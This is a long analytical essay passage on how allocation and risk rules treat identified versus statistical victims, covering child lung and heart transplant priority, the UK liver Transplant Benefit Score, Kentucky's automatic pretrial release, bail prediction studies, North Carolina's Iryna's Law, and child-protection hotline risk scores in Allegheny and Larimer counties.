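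Both sides therefore cited a lack of evidence, which doesn't explain why children should come last. The most useful figure would have been how often children died on the list compared with adults. That is hard to measure in such a small group. If 30 children are waiting and each has a 20% chance of dying within the year, the number of deaths will be between 2 and 10 about 96% of the time. But the rule was nearly nine years old, and OPTN could have checked it long before a family sued. If about 30 different children had waited each year, OPTN could have pooled the records from all those years and estimated a 20% death rate to within about five percentage points.

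In 2014 the network's board made the exceptions permanent. *The End of "Under 12"* (Burton, 2014) reports that a hospital can now ask to put a child under 12 on both lists, and that adult lungs go to the child if the child's case is more urgent than that of the adult at the top of the adult list. Officials said it was the first time a lawsuit had led to a change in policy. William Mahle, a heart specialist on the committee that recommended the original exceptions, thought the network felt it couldn't oppose a change that the courts and some of the public supported. That may explain why the network acted, but it isn't evidence about who benefits most from adult lungs.

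### Exceptions for children's hearts

A later change to the rules for allocating hearts to children shows what can happen when exceptions become common. In March 2016, OPTN gave top priority to children born with serious heart defects and a lower priority to most children with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because doctors could often manage cardiomyopathy with drugs.

Doctors responded by seeking more exceptions for children with cardiomyopathy. In the region that includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, such exceptions rose by 24 percentage points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Heart-transplant rules meant to save more children haven't worked as hoped* (2019). Survival on the waiting list didn't improve for any group of children, and it got slightly worse for some with cardiomyopathy who didn't have top priority.

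Many of the doctors were probably right that their patients were in danger. Some small children can't use the implanted pumps that keep others alive, and the rule may have given them too low a priority. But a doctor who asks for an exception sees one patient and has no reason to consider a child with the same disease in another hospital. If every doctor succeeds, all the children have top priority, and that status can no longer be used to decide who should go first.

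A high rate of exceptions can therefore mean that the rule is wrong, or that doctors are good at arguing for their own patients. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the children with exceptions were in as much danger as those who qualified normally. Brian Feingold, the senior author of the study that found the increase, said doctors had no reliable way to predict how long a particular child could survive without a transplant.

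### A liver score that stops counting after five years

Until 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to a local transplant center, which gave it to the sickest suitable patient. That year NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, introduced a national scheme. It ranks most adult patients by their Transplant Benefit Score and offers livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest score. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

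*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how designers chose the UK's score for allocating livers. They built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated what would have happened to past patients if livers had gone to those in most need, those likely to live longest after a transplant, or those with the largest difference between the two predictions. The third rule gave the best results for deaths and years of life, so the designers used that difference as the score.

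The subtraction is simple, but both predictions stop after five years. A patient who is likely to live for 40 years after a transplant gets no more credit than one who is likely to live for exactly five. In 2024 researchers tested the effect of age by applying the score to records of patients assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. The median patient was equally ill in both of the age groups they compared, according to the blood-test score that UK doctors use to measure liver disease. The medians for survival and benefit were:

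| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high. About 85% of patients live at least five years (1,826 days) after a transplant, so the first row is nearly the same for both groups. Almost all of the difference comes from how soon patients would die without a liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, though it is meant to measure benefit.

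The two scores differ by 611 days, or about 20 months. If younger patients typically lived 20 months longer than older ones after the fifth year, counting that time would close the gap. The difference needed is somewhat larger, because some younger patients would also survive past five years without a transplant, but a 35-year-old with a working liver can normally expect to outlive a 65-year-old by much more than that.

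The designers chose a five-year limit because they didn't have longer records. A patient group told officials in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate what younger people stood to gain.

### Who gained from the score and who lost

Supporters of the score can cite Allen and colleagues, who found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, without any drop in survival after transplants. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the list became similar across age groups. This suggests that older patients had also been statistical victims, dying more often under the old system without newspaper coverage.

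The improvement has been less steady since then. Among patients who joined the list in the three years before March 2017, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since 2018, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The early results therefore don't represent the whole period. The worst years don't prove that the score stopped working, though, because the pandemic disrupted part of that time.

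The disadvantage to younger patients became widely known through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions. She found out by accident that a score would determine whether she was offered a liver. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that her doctors knew little about the score and couldn't override it, and that she couldn't appeal. NHS staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the calculation. She eventually found a web app, built by a surgeon and data scientist, that let her calculate scores and see how much age mattered.

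One liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach it before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. Younger patients were already waiting longer before 2018, according to the website agediscrimination.info, so the score did not create the whole gap in waiting times.

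A long wait can seriously harm patients who survive it. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths but asked for quality of life to count. One patient, who got a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while on the list. Another was too ill to work by the second year of a three-year wait. The score doesn't reflect either patient's suffering, because it counts days alive regardless of their quality.

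Doctors have had one way to help such patients, because transplant centers still choose who gets livers from donors who die after their heart stops. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood, calls those livers a lifeline for some of its members. In effect, the centers use them to override the score unofficially. This helps patients whom the score ranks too low, but hides part of the harm the score would do on its own.

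### How the score has changed

Patients with liver cancer were also losing out, for a different reason. The score predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. One likely cause is that its designers fitted separate models to the two groups, which differed in other ways. In the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant found the problem through routine monitoring and revised the calculation in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the part of the score for patients without cancer.

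The 2022 revision shows that a formula can be revised without a named victim. Staff could see from the allocation records that one category of patients was getting almost no livers. The effect of age was visible in the same records, and the patient group had predicted it, but the five-year limit stayed in place through both changes. An analyst could have found most of what Meredith's case revealed, but the case made the problem much harder to ignore.

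An official review followed. Its September 2025 draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with extra measures such as quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also called for a public calculator and an immediate way to appeal against a patient's priority. In *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support welcomed the proposals but noted that some earlier changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December and that Ian Rowe, one of the researchers behind the 2024 modelling, would help lead its implementation.

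Moving back to need would not automatically help younger patients, because the present score already tracks need closely, and a patient likely to die in 263 days has a more urgent need than one likely to live for 861. To raise younger patients' priority, the new scheme must give weight to either years of life beyond the fifth or the harm of waiting. Some older patients will lose their place under either choice.

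### What the UK appeals panel's record measures

The UK already has a national appeals panel for liver transplants, which decides whether patients who fall outside the standard criteria can join the list. Meredith needed a different kind of decision. Patients who win an appeal normally compete under the usual rules, although the panel can approve a patient for the "super-urgent" category, which brings priority. Each of the seven transplant centers has one vote, but the center making the appeal can't use its own. An appeal needs four votes to succeed.

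A study published in January 2026 examined all 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020. The panel approved 128 of them, or 86%, including all ten for children. Of the 118 adults approved, 95 received a liver, and 98% of those recipients were alive after one year and 90% after five. Nationally, the figures for adults having a first, non-urgent transplant were about 95% and 83%.

The researchers conclude that the panel extends access safely. Their results do show that its members didn't waste livers on patients who soon died. But the comparison with other patients is biased in the panel's favor, because the adults who received livers after an appeal were younger. Their median age was 39, while the median for adults joining the ordinary list in recent years has been about 55.

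The study doesn't estimate what happened to the people who waited longer because of the appeals. To judge whether the livers did more good this way, the researchers would need to know how long the appeal patients would have lived without them and how much the patients they displaced would have gained, but they report neither. They say that without a matched comparison group, they can't conclude that the panel ensures equity.

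The uncounted harm to other patients is probably small in relation to the whole list. About 100 patients, including nine children, received livers from dead donors after appeals in ten years. UK surgeons carried out about 1,000 such transplants in the year before the 2018 scheme began, so appeals took about 1% of the supply. Analysts could estimate the harm by replaying past allocations without the appeals and counting the deaths, as the designers of the Transplant Benefit Score did to compare different rules.

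The record of appeals is more useful as a test of the listing criteria. Patients with some conditions, such as acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, have repeatedly won appeals. The researchers ask whether the standard criteria should include these conditions. Including them would also help patients whose doctors never thought of appealing. But appeals, like other complaints, don't reveal mistakes that benefit the person concerned.

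### Exposing a bad rule or jumping the queue

Sarah Meredith's complaint applied to younger patients in general, so it would have been equally valid without her name. It showed that the score was failing to do what the scheme intended, which was to increase the years of life gained from each liver. Removing the five-year limit would help people who had never spoken to a reporter. If the NHS had instead kept the score and moved Meredith up the list, it would have helped one young patient at the expense of others, some of them probably young too.

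Sarah Murnaghan's case is more mixed. Her doctor's testimony applied to a whole group of children, and Javier Acosta could use the same argument the next day. Baylson also let her compete with adults on the basis of her condition, so he didn't put her ahead of anyone who was sicker by the same measure. In these respects, her case exposed a questionable rule. For the first few days, however, only children whose families had gone to court benefited, although Sebelius had said others were equally sick. The exception process that OPTN set up on 10 June was fairer because any hospital could apply.

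A patient jumps the queue when the reason for moving them up applies equally to people who stay where they are. Press coverage and a persistent doctor are two such reasons. If everyone with the same claim received the same exception, their order wouldn't change. An official can test a request by finding the other patients to whom the argument applies and working out what would happen to the list if they all received the exception.

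The UK has changed a rule very similar to the one that held back Sarah Murnaghan. Children needing a heart transplant used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and those in urgent need waited up to five times as long as urgent adults. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgent children would come first for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The agency expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third.

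Doctors and families had campaigned for the change with figures for the whole group as well as individual stories. A wait five times as long is strong evidence of a problem, though it doesn't show how many children died because of it, or how many adults will die if they wait longer instead. Most of the extra hearts for children would otherwise have gone to adults. For each one, the matching software can identify the adult who would have been first under the old rule, so NHS Blood and Transplant could follow those patients and publish what happens to them.

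## Automatic release before trial

A transplant service can follow the patients it passes over, but when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

When someone released before trial kills a person, the public is likely to notice. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) describes the public outcry and demands for more detention that follow.

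A defendant jailed needlessly may lose a job, a home or custody of a child. Dobbie and Yang report that one in five felony defendants detained in the 75 largest US counties were later acquitted or had their charges dismissed. This figure doesn't measure needless detention, because many guilty defendants would also have come back to court without causing trouble.

### Kentucky's Administrative Release program

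Until 2013, a judge in Kentucky decided the terms of release for everyone the police arrested. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned the judge within 24 hours, and the judge usually decided within a few minutes. Release on recognizance cost the defendant nothing. Under unsecured bail, defendants went home but could owe money if they missed court or committed a new offense. Under money bail, they stayed in jail until they paid.

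Between 2013 and 2017 the state phased in a program called Administrative Release, which made release on recognizance the default for low-level cases. The pretrial officer checked three conditions, and no judge considered the case if the defendant met them all:

- The arrest was for a new offense, and not for something like missing court or breaking the terms of an earlier release.
- Every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
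- The defendant scored below 8 on a risk scale from 2 to 12, which the officer calculated with a formula called the Public Safety Assessment.

Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had previously been sentenced to jail for a misdemeanor would score 8 and still have to go before a judge. About 21% of all cases qualified for automatic release. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) studied what happened in those cases.

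Judges had been releasing only 19.8% of these low-risk defendants on recognizance. Albright relates this to what earlier researchers called "asymmetric penalties in errors," because the public can blame a judge for a crime that follows a lenient decision but seldom notices an unnecessarily strict one. This one-sided review may not be the whole explanation. Albright also estimates that defendants judges chose to release on recognizance were about half as likely to miss court as those who got the same terms because of the program. The judges were too cautious with most defendants, but they could tell some of the lower-risk ones from the higher-risk ones.

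### What happened to the people Kentucky released

Albright compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the same 99 counties, because changes in crime, policing and court practice could distort a simple comparison of the years before and after the program. In the counties that joined in January 2017, the share of eligible defendants released on recognizance rose from 20% to 90%, while the share of ineligible defendants barely changed. The program's estimated effect is the change among eligible defendants minus the change among ineligible ones.

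The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the program. Their trends were parallel before it began, which supports this assumption. Albright also found no sign that police made more arrests, that officials manipulated eligibility or that judges became harsher towards everyone else.

| Eligible defendants | Before the program | Estimated change | Change per year |
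|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | About 43% less | 223,000 fewer hours |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | Up 3.3 percentage points | About 364 more people |
| Rearrested before trial | 8.4% | Up 0.7 percentage points | About 79 more people |

The increase in missed court dates is statistically significant, but the increase in rearrests is not. The 95% confidence interval for rearrests runs from a fall of 0.28 percentage points to a rise of 1.68, or from about 31 fewer rearrests a year to about 185 more. At the central estimate of 79 more, the program spared defendants 118 days in jail for each additional rearrest. At the top of the interval, it spared them about 50 days. Of the 79 additional rearrests, 34 were for violent offenses, or one for every 273 days in jail spared, but the increase in violent offenses is not statistically significant either.

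Defendants who miss a court date often return later. According to Dobbie and Yang, 17% of felony defendants released in large counties in 2009 missed a date, but only 3% had not returned to court after a year.

Albright's results cover everything the program changed, including the time saved by not waiting for a judge. To estimate the effect of ending money bail alone, she compared counties that had relied mainly on money bail before the program with counties that had relied mainly on unsecured bail. Unsecured bail had little effect on behavior, while money bail had more. Of the defendants who no longer had to pay money bail, 47% got out within a day when they otherwise would not have, and 4.6% were rearrested when they otherwise would not have been. That is about ten people spared a longer stay in jail for each new rearrest.

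The average bail had been only $360, which means many of these people were in jail because they couldn't quickly find a few hundred dollars. The ten-to-one ratio is uncertain, though, because the effect on rearrests was statistically significant under only one of Albright's two methods. The ratio also depends on arrest records, which leave out some new offenses and include some innocent people.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. A longer stay in jail can make someone lose a job, while a rearrest can be for anything from shoplifting to assault. For the defendants Kentucky chose, the program seems worthwhile even near the pessimistic end of the estimates, unless one thinks an average rearrest is worse than 50 days in jail. Albright's analysis suggests that it also saved the government money. The results are much less informative about defendants charged with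 violent felonies, whose release was still up to judges.

### What would the jailed defendants have done?

An earlier and more famous study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a formula could improve on judges across a much wider range of cases. It used a machine-learning model trained on bail decisions in New York City. In separate simulations, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, and reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

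The difficulty was selective labels, meaning that the records show whether released defendants came back to court but not whether jailed ones would have. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem because New York assigns cases to judges roughly at random within a given courtroom and shift. Judges on the same shift therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

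Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court. Suppose also that, of the 100 people the model rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900, 40 missed court. If the lenient judge had jailed those 100, there would have been 800 releases and 50 missed dates, 22 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. No outcome has to be guessed, because all 900 people were released.

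This method works only for simulating a lenient judge becoming stricter. To simulate releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, researchers have to estimate outcomes that never occurred. If the judges noticed something worrying that isn't in the records, such as a defendant's behavior in court, estimates based on similar defendants who were released would be too optimistic.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies a more cautious method to the same records. In the example, the lenient judge jailed 100 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could have missed court if released. The total for the 1,000 defendants therefore lies between 90 and 190. The strict judge's 1,000 defendants are similar, so the same range applies to them. Since 72 of those the strict judge released missed court, between 18 and 118 of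 the 200 in jail would have done so, or 9% to 59%. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require any guess about what the judge saw.

Rambachan and Ludwig used bounds of this kind to test whether any accurate beliefs about risk could explain a judge's decisions. No such beliefs could explain the decisions of at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, who treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. The finding supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that judges make predictable mistakes, but establishes this only for a minority of the judges. It also relies on the assumption that a judge's priorities depend only on a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age and the seriousness of the charge. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York changed its bail law in 2019.

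Albright raises a different problem with studies that compare lenient and strict judges, many of which assume that a judge affects a defendant's conduct only by keeping them in jail. In Kentucky, money bail probably also gave people who had paid it a reason to turn up to court. Comparing judges also can't directly show what would happen under a default more lenient than any of them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (December 2025) addresses this by placing bounds on what would happen if New York's judges released everyone.

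Judges who can overrule a formula don't necessarily correct for what it misses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most would have done about as well by choosing their overrides at random.

### Who can sue over a release, and who over a detention

New Jersey also uses the Public Safety Assessment, to advise judges. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind it, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, in 2017, after a man whom a state court had released days earlier allegedly murdered her son Christian. Rodgers argued that the score was a defective product, which would have made the foundation liable without proof of carelessness.

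In March 2020, a federal appeals court rejected the claim in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (Krause, 2020). It held that the score is not a "product" under New Jersey law, because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and a formula for estimating risk isn't a tangible object or anything like one. The court considered the formula closer to information or advice, and said strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free-speech problems.

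The appeals court didn't decide whether the score was any good. The trial judge had also held that Rodgers hadn't plausibly shown that the score caused her son's death, but the appeals court left that question open. Her claims against two state officials had ended earlier, without barring her from bringing them again. The decision isn't binding precedent, so other courts don't have to treat risk scores the same way.

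People detained needlessly also have difficulty getting redress. A defendant can ask a judge to reconsider bail, but a claim for compensation would be hard to win because nobody can prove what the defendant would have done if free. A shoplifter who spent three days in jail and lost a cleaning job may also struggle to find a lawyer willing to take the case. Rodgers at least knew that she had suffered a loss and which release had preceded it. US judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings, so neither she nor the shoplifter could expect to recover anything from the judge.

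A class action is better suited to the hidden error of detaining people who would have behaved well, because it can challenge a practice without showing who they are. Opponents of money bail brought one in 2016 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The court dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, but campaigning around it helped bring about a state law that encouraged alternatives to cash bail. Rodgers and the Cook County plaintiffs both lost in court, so the two errors differ mainly in how easily someone can recognize them and connect them to a decision.

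A detainee can also become widely known. Dobbie and Yang cite Kalief Browder, who died after spending two years in solitary confinement while awaiting a trial that never happened. His case drew attention to extreme detention. A newspaper is less likely to report on someone who spends a weekend in jail for lack of $360.

### Iryna's Law

On 22 August 2025 a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a light-rail train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Months earlier, a court had released the suspect on a written promise to appear, WSOC-TV reported. He had a history of arrests and a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and his last arrest had been for misusing the 911 emergency line, according to the Durham Voice.

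State legislators responded with Iryna's Law, which took effect on 1 December 2025. *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2026) explains the new rules. The law abolished written promises to appear. It also created a presumption against release based solely on the charge for anyone accused of an offense on a list of violent crimes, so a magistrate's default is now to keep the person in jail. Whatever the new charge, defendants with at least three convictions for fairly serious offenses in the past ten years, each from a separate court session, must post a secured bond, with or without electronic house arrest.

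When officials release somebody in either group, they must explain the terms in writing. A magistrate who fails to do so may face suspension or removal. Bromell describes the requirement as applying to orders that authorize release, so it adds to the record of decisions that might prove too lenient but not of those that might prove too strict. Requiring reasons for a risky release is sensible, and an investigator would want to read them after a killing, but the requirement also gives an unsure magistrate another reason to choose jail.

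The law only partly fits the case that inspired it. The suspect's last arrest was for misuse of 911, which isn't on the list of violent offenses, so the presumption against release wouldn't have applied. He couldn't have been released on a written promise to appear in court, but he might have qualified for an unsecured bond, depending on his previous convictions. Another provision, which requires officials to start proceedings for involuntary psychiatric commitment in some cases, seems to fit the case better. Legislators postponed it for a year, to December 2026.

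Jail populations have grown since the law took effect. WHQR's *New report links rising North Carolina jail populations to Iryna's Law* (2026) describes an analysis by the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, an advocacy group that blames the law. The group found that the state's jail population had risen by nearly 18% in a year, the largest annual increase on record, and that 38 jails were over capacity. Crumpler (2026) reports that the average number of people in jail in Charlotte's county rose from 1,530 in November 2025 to 2,016 in June 2026. In Wake County, the number held without the option of bond rose from 198 on the day the law took effect to 424 by late April.

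The Wake figures are the strongest sign that the law is responsible, because they count the kind of detention it was meant to increase. The statewide total is harder to interpret because, as Crumpler notes, jails were also holding 1,432 people whom understaffed state prisons couldn't take, and sheriffs also blamed slow courts and a lack of mental health care. In July the state sheriffs' association, which had supported the law, knew of no formal analysis of the law's effect on jail populations.

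Supporters expect the law to prevent crimes by people who would otherwise have gone free, which could justify a good deal of detention. North Carolina's jails held about 22,500 people in April, so an 18% rise means roughly 3,000 more people in jail on an average day. Suppose the law caused half of the increase, and a year in jail is half as good as a year at home. Detainees would then lose the equivalent of about 750 years of life annually, as much as 15 homicide victims who each had 50 years left to live. The law may do more good than harm if it prevents 15 such killings a year, or a few killings and many serious assaults, but not if it prevents one or two killings and little else. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the jails, which weakens the case for the law, and the time served that courts often deduct from later sentences, which strengthens it. Nobody has published an estimate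 of the number of crimes prevented.

Illinois moved its default in the opposite direction in September 2023, when it ended money bail and restricted detention to defendants whom prosecutors can show to be dangerous or likely to flee. One mayor had called this the most dangerous law he had ever seen. In the first year, violent crime fell by about 6% and missed court dates stayed at around 15%, according to Fox News' *What happened after the country's 'most dangerous law' went into effect*. This counts against predictions of a large surge in crime, but it doesn't show that the law made people safer, because crime was already declining from its pandemic peak. Some rural sheriffs say the figures miss a different harm, because people addicted to drugs now leave jail within minutes, before they have sobered up or seen anyone about treatment.

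The effect on detention in Illinois has also been smaller than the first results suggested. In *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) found that jail populations fell by 14% in urban counties and 25% in rural ones during the first year. By July 2025 they had rebounded considerably, though they remained lower statewide.

### When a killing reveals a faulty rule

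Iryna's Law can't help Zarutska, but it might save future passengers and neighbors. They are statistical victims just as much as the defendants who may lose their jobs, so the law isn't a simple case of favoring an identified victim over statistical ones. The future passengers and neighbors also have a strong claim to protection, because they have done nothing to bring the danger on themselves, they have no say in the release, and death can't be undone.

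Not all victims of wrongful releases become visible, either. In September 2017 Cook County's chief judge introduced rules that raised the share of defendants released before trial from about 72% to 81%. His office later reported that crime had not increased, partly because the share of released defendants who committed new offenses had stayed stable. Cassell and Fowles, in *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime*, reply that a stable rate among more people means more victims. They estimate that the number of released defendants who faced new charges rose by 45%, and the number who faced new charges for violent crimes by 33%.

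Their basic point is correct, but it can't account for figures that large. With the same number of defendants and a stable rate of new offenses, the increase in releases would have raised the number of people facing new charges by only about 12%. Most of the 45% must therefore have other causes, including the corrections Cassell and Fowles made to the county's data.

Cassell and Fowles also note that prosecutors dropped 70% of aggravated domestic violence cases after the change, up from 56%. They infer that more abusers got out and frightened their victims into silence. The figures can't prove this, since prosecutors drop cases for other reasons, but the danger is real. A woman who withdraws her complaint because her partner is back home leaves no record of a failed release, so an agency that corrected only for the hidden harms of detention would overlook her.

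A single killing is stronger evidence against a release rule when a good rule would rarely lead to one. Suppose a sound release policy in a large state would result in an average of one killing a year, and a faulty policy in three. At least one killing would occur in 63% of years under the sound policy and 95% under the faulty one, so news of a killing barely helps officials tell which policy they have. In a small program like Kentucky's, a sound policy might lead to an average of one killing every 20 years, and a faulty policy to one every two years. The chance of at least one killing in a given year is then about 5% under the sound policy and 39% under the faulty one. A killing is about eight times as likely under the faulty policy, so officials should take it as a serious warning.

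The details of the case can reveal flaws that the death alone does not. An investigator may find that the court never saw a record of earlier threats, or that the score gave no weight to an illness that made violence more likely. The same gap would affect other defendants, and bereaved relatives are often the only people with both the motive and the standing to make officials look for it. But a court can easily dispose of a lawsuit without examining the rule, as the decision in Rodgers's case shows.

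Once investigators have found the gap, they can look up earlier defendants with the same history and count what happened after their release. Suppose there were 2,000 of them, and jailing each for three months would have prevented every killing they committed. That would have meant 500 years in jail, or 250 years lost if a year in jail again counts as half a year lost. If one of the 2,000 killed somebody, those 250 years would have saved a victim with perhaps 50 years left. If 20 of them did, the loss would have been 12.5 years per victim, and the old rule was indefensible.

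## Risk scores on a child-protection hotline

A hotline screener who hears that a child may be neglected faces much the same choice as a judge setting bail. But both errors on the hotline harm children, while the two errors in bail cases mostly harm different groups, defendants and victims of crime. If the agency leaves a family alone, a child may stay in danger. If it investigates, a stranger questions the child and the child's teachers and relatives, and a few investigations end with a court placing the child in foster care.

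Screeners rarely find out which error they have made. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, didn't learn what happened to families after the call, except that when a child died they might hear that they had dismissed a report about that child. This review was one-sided because it could alert them to a mistaken dismissal but not to an unnecessary investigation.

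### One score, two defaults

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first automated risk model in American child protection. It uses county records on the people in a household to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child removed from the home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

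Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. The tool therefore matters only for the other reports, mostly of neglect, which make up about 82% of the total according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). A review of the research that Allegheny County DHS, the county's Department of Human Services, published in April 2024 gives these rules:

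| Type of report | Default |
|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | Don't investigate |
| Any other combination of score and ages | None; the screener sees the score and makes a recommendation |
| Abuse as state law defines it | The law requires an investigation whatever the score |

When either of the first two rules applies, the screener sees a notice of high or low risk but no number. Supervisors can override both defaults. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in 2023 a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate a high-risk family, but investigating a low-risk family required no such approval.

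The county has changed the low-risk default over time. It initially covered about 4% of reports. As late as 2023, it required a score below 11 and no child under 12, so the 2024 version covers more families. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page current in October 2026, describes the tool as still in use but doesn't give the thresholds.

### How much the defaults change

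Chouldechova and colleagues found in 2018 that, in the tool's early years, supervisors overrode about a quarter of its default decisions to investigate. Before the tool existed, screeners had dismissed about a quarter of the highest-risk reports. If the two groups of reports are comparable, the default changed little at first.

During the first year, a software fault caused screeners to see some wrong scores, which created an accidental test of how closely they followed the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones they had seen. The county takes this as a sign that its staff don't defer blindly to the software. The test was a mild one because the fault affected a small fraction of reports and the wrong score was usually close to the right one.

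Research on caseworkers' discussions also suggests that scores have limited influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports that workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and noticed very high or low ones, but seldom changed their decisions to match. A default could have more effect than a score alone, because someone has to act to override it.

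Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported after a 2019 update. The chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of high-risk cases. Among investigated children, the share removed within 180 days fell by 2.7 points. That share also fell by 1.5 points in abuse cases, where the tool played no part in the decision to investigate, leaving about 1.2 points attributable to the tool and the policies that came with it.

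Even that remainder is hard to interpret, because the later period included the pandemic and a fall in removals could mean that children were safer or that officials were more reluctant to remove them. The evaluations also differ on whether investigations became more likely to lead the county to open a case. Rittenhouse and colleagues found an increase, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a decrease of about 20%.

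The two evaluations agree more closely about race. Before the tool, screeners investigated Black children more often than white children with the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. Among investigated children, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Two of the three researchers on that study had built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who didn't build it, also found that racial gaps generally narrowed, though a few of the longer-term ones widened.

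A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children. The gap can shrink because the agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues don't claim to know whether children were better off.

### The Larimer County trial

A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, comes closer to answering that question. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score much like Allegheny's. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not the agency visited the family, so these data largely avoid the problem of selective labels.

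Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. If the score made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The children also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (*p* = 0.046). The result is promising, but it needs repeating because the researchers had registered only the six measures in advance, not the index.

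The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. They seem to have made better choices about which reports to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had just told them.

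Larimer's tool set no defaults, and consulting it was voluntary. The trial is therefore better evidence for showing staff a score than for Allegheny's rule that a high score triggers an investigation. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing teams to investigate high-scoring children would probably have produced worse results than letting the teams choose. One reason is that in the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the top score. Those children were at high risk, but another visit may have added little.

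The county's review also cites an early version of the paper on the trial as evidence that such tools roughly halve racial gaps. In the February 2026 version, Grimon and Mills report that the narrowing of gaps in harm isn't statistically significant, and that an earlier test looked highly significant because they had made a mistake using their statistical software. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black.

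### The critics and the county

Critics say the Allegheny tool adds to the surveillance of families who already have a lot of contact with the government. The model draws on foster-care histories, arrest records and the use of other county services. Families who can pay for private help leave fewer such records. The model also learned from past removals, which are decisions by officials, so it could repeat their mistakes. The county's web page now describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", but its 2024 review described it as the likelihood of removal.

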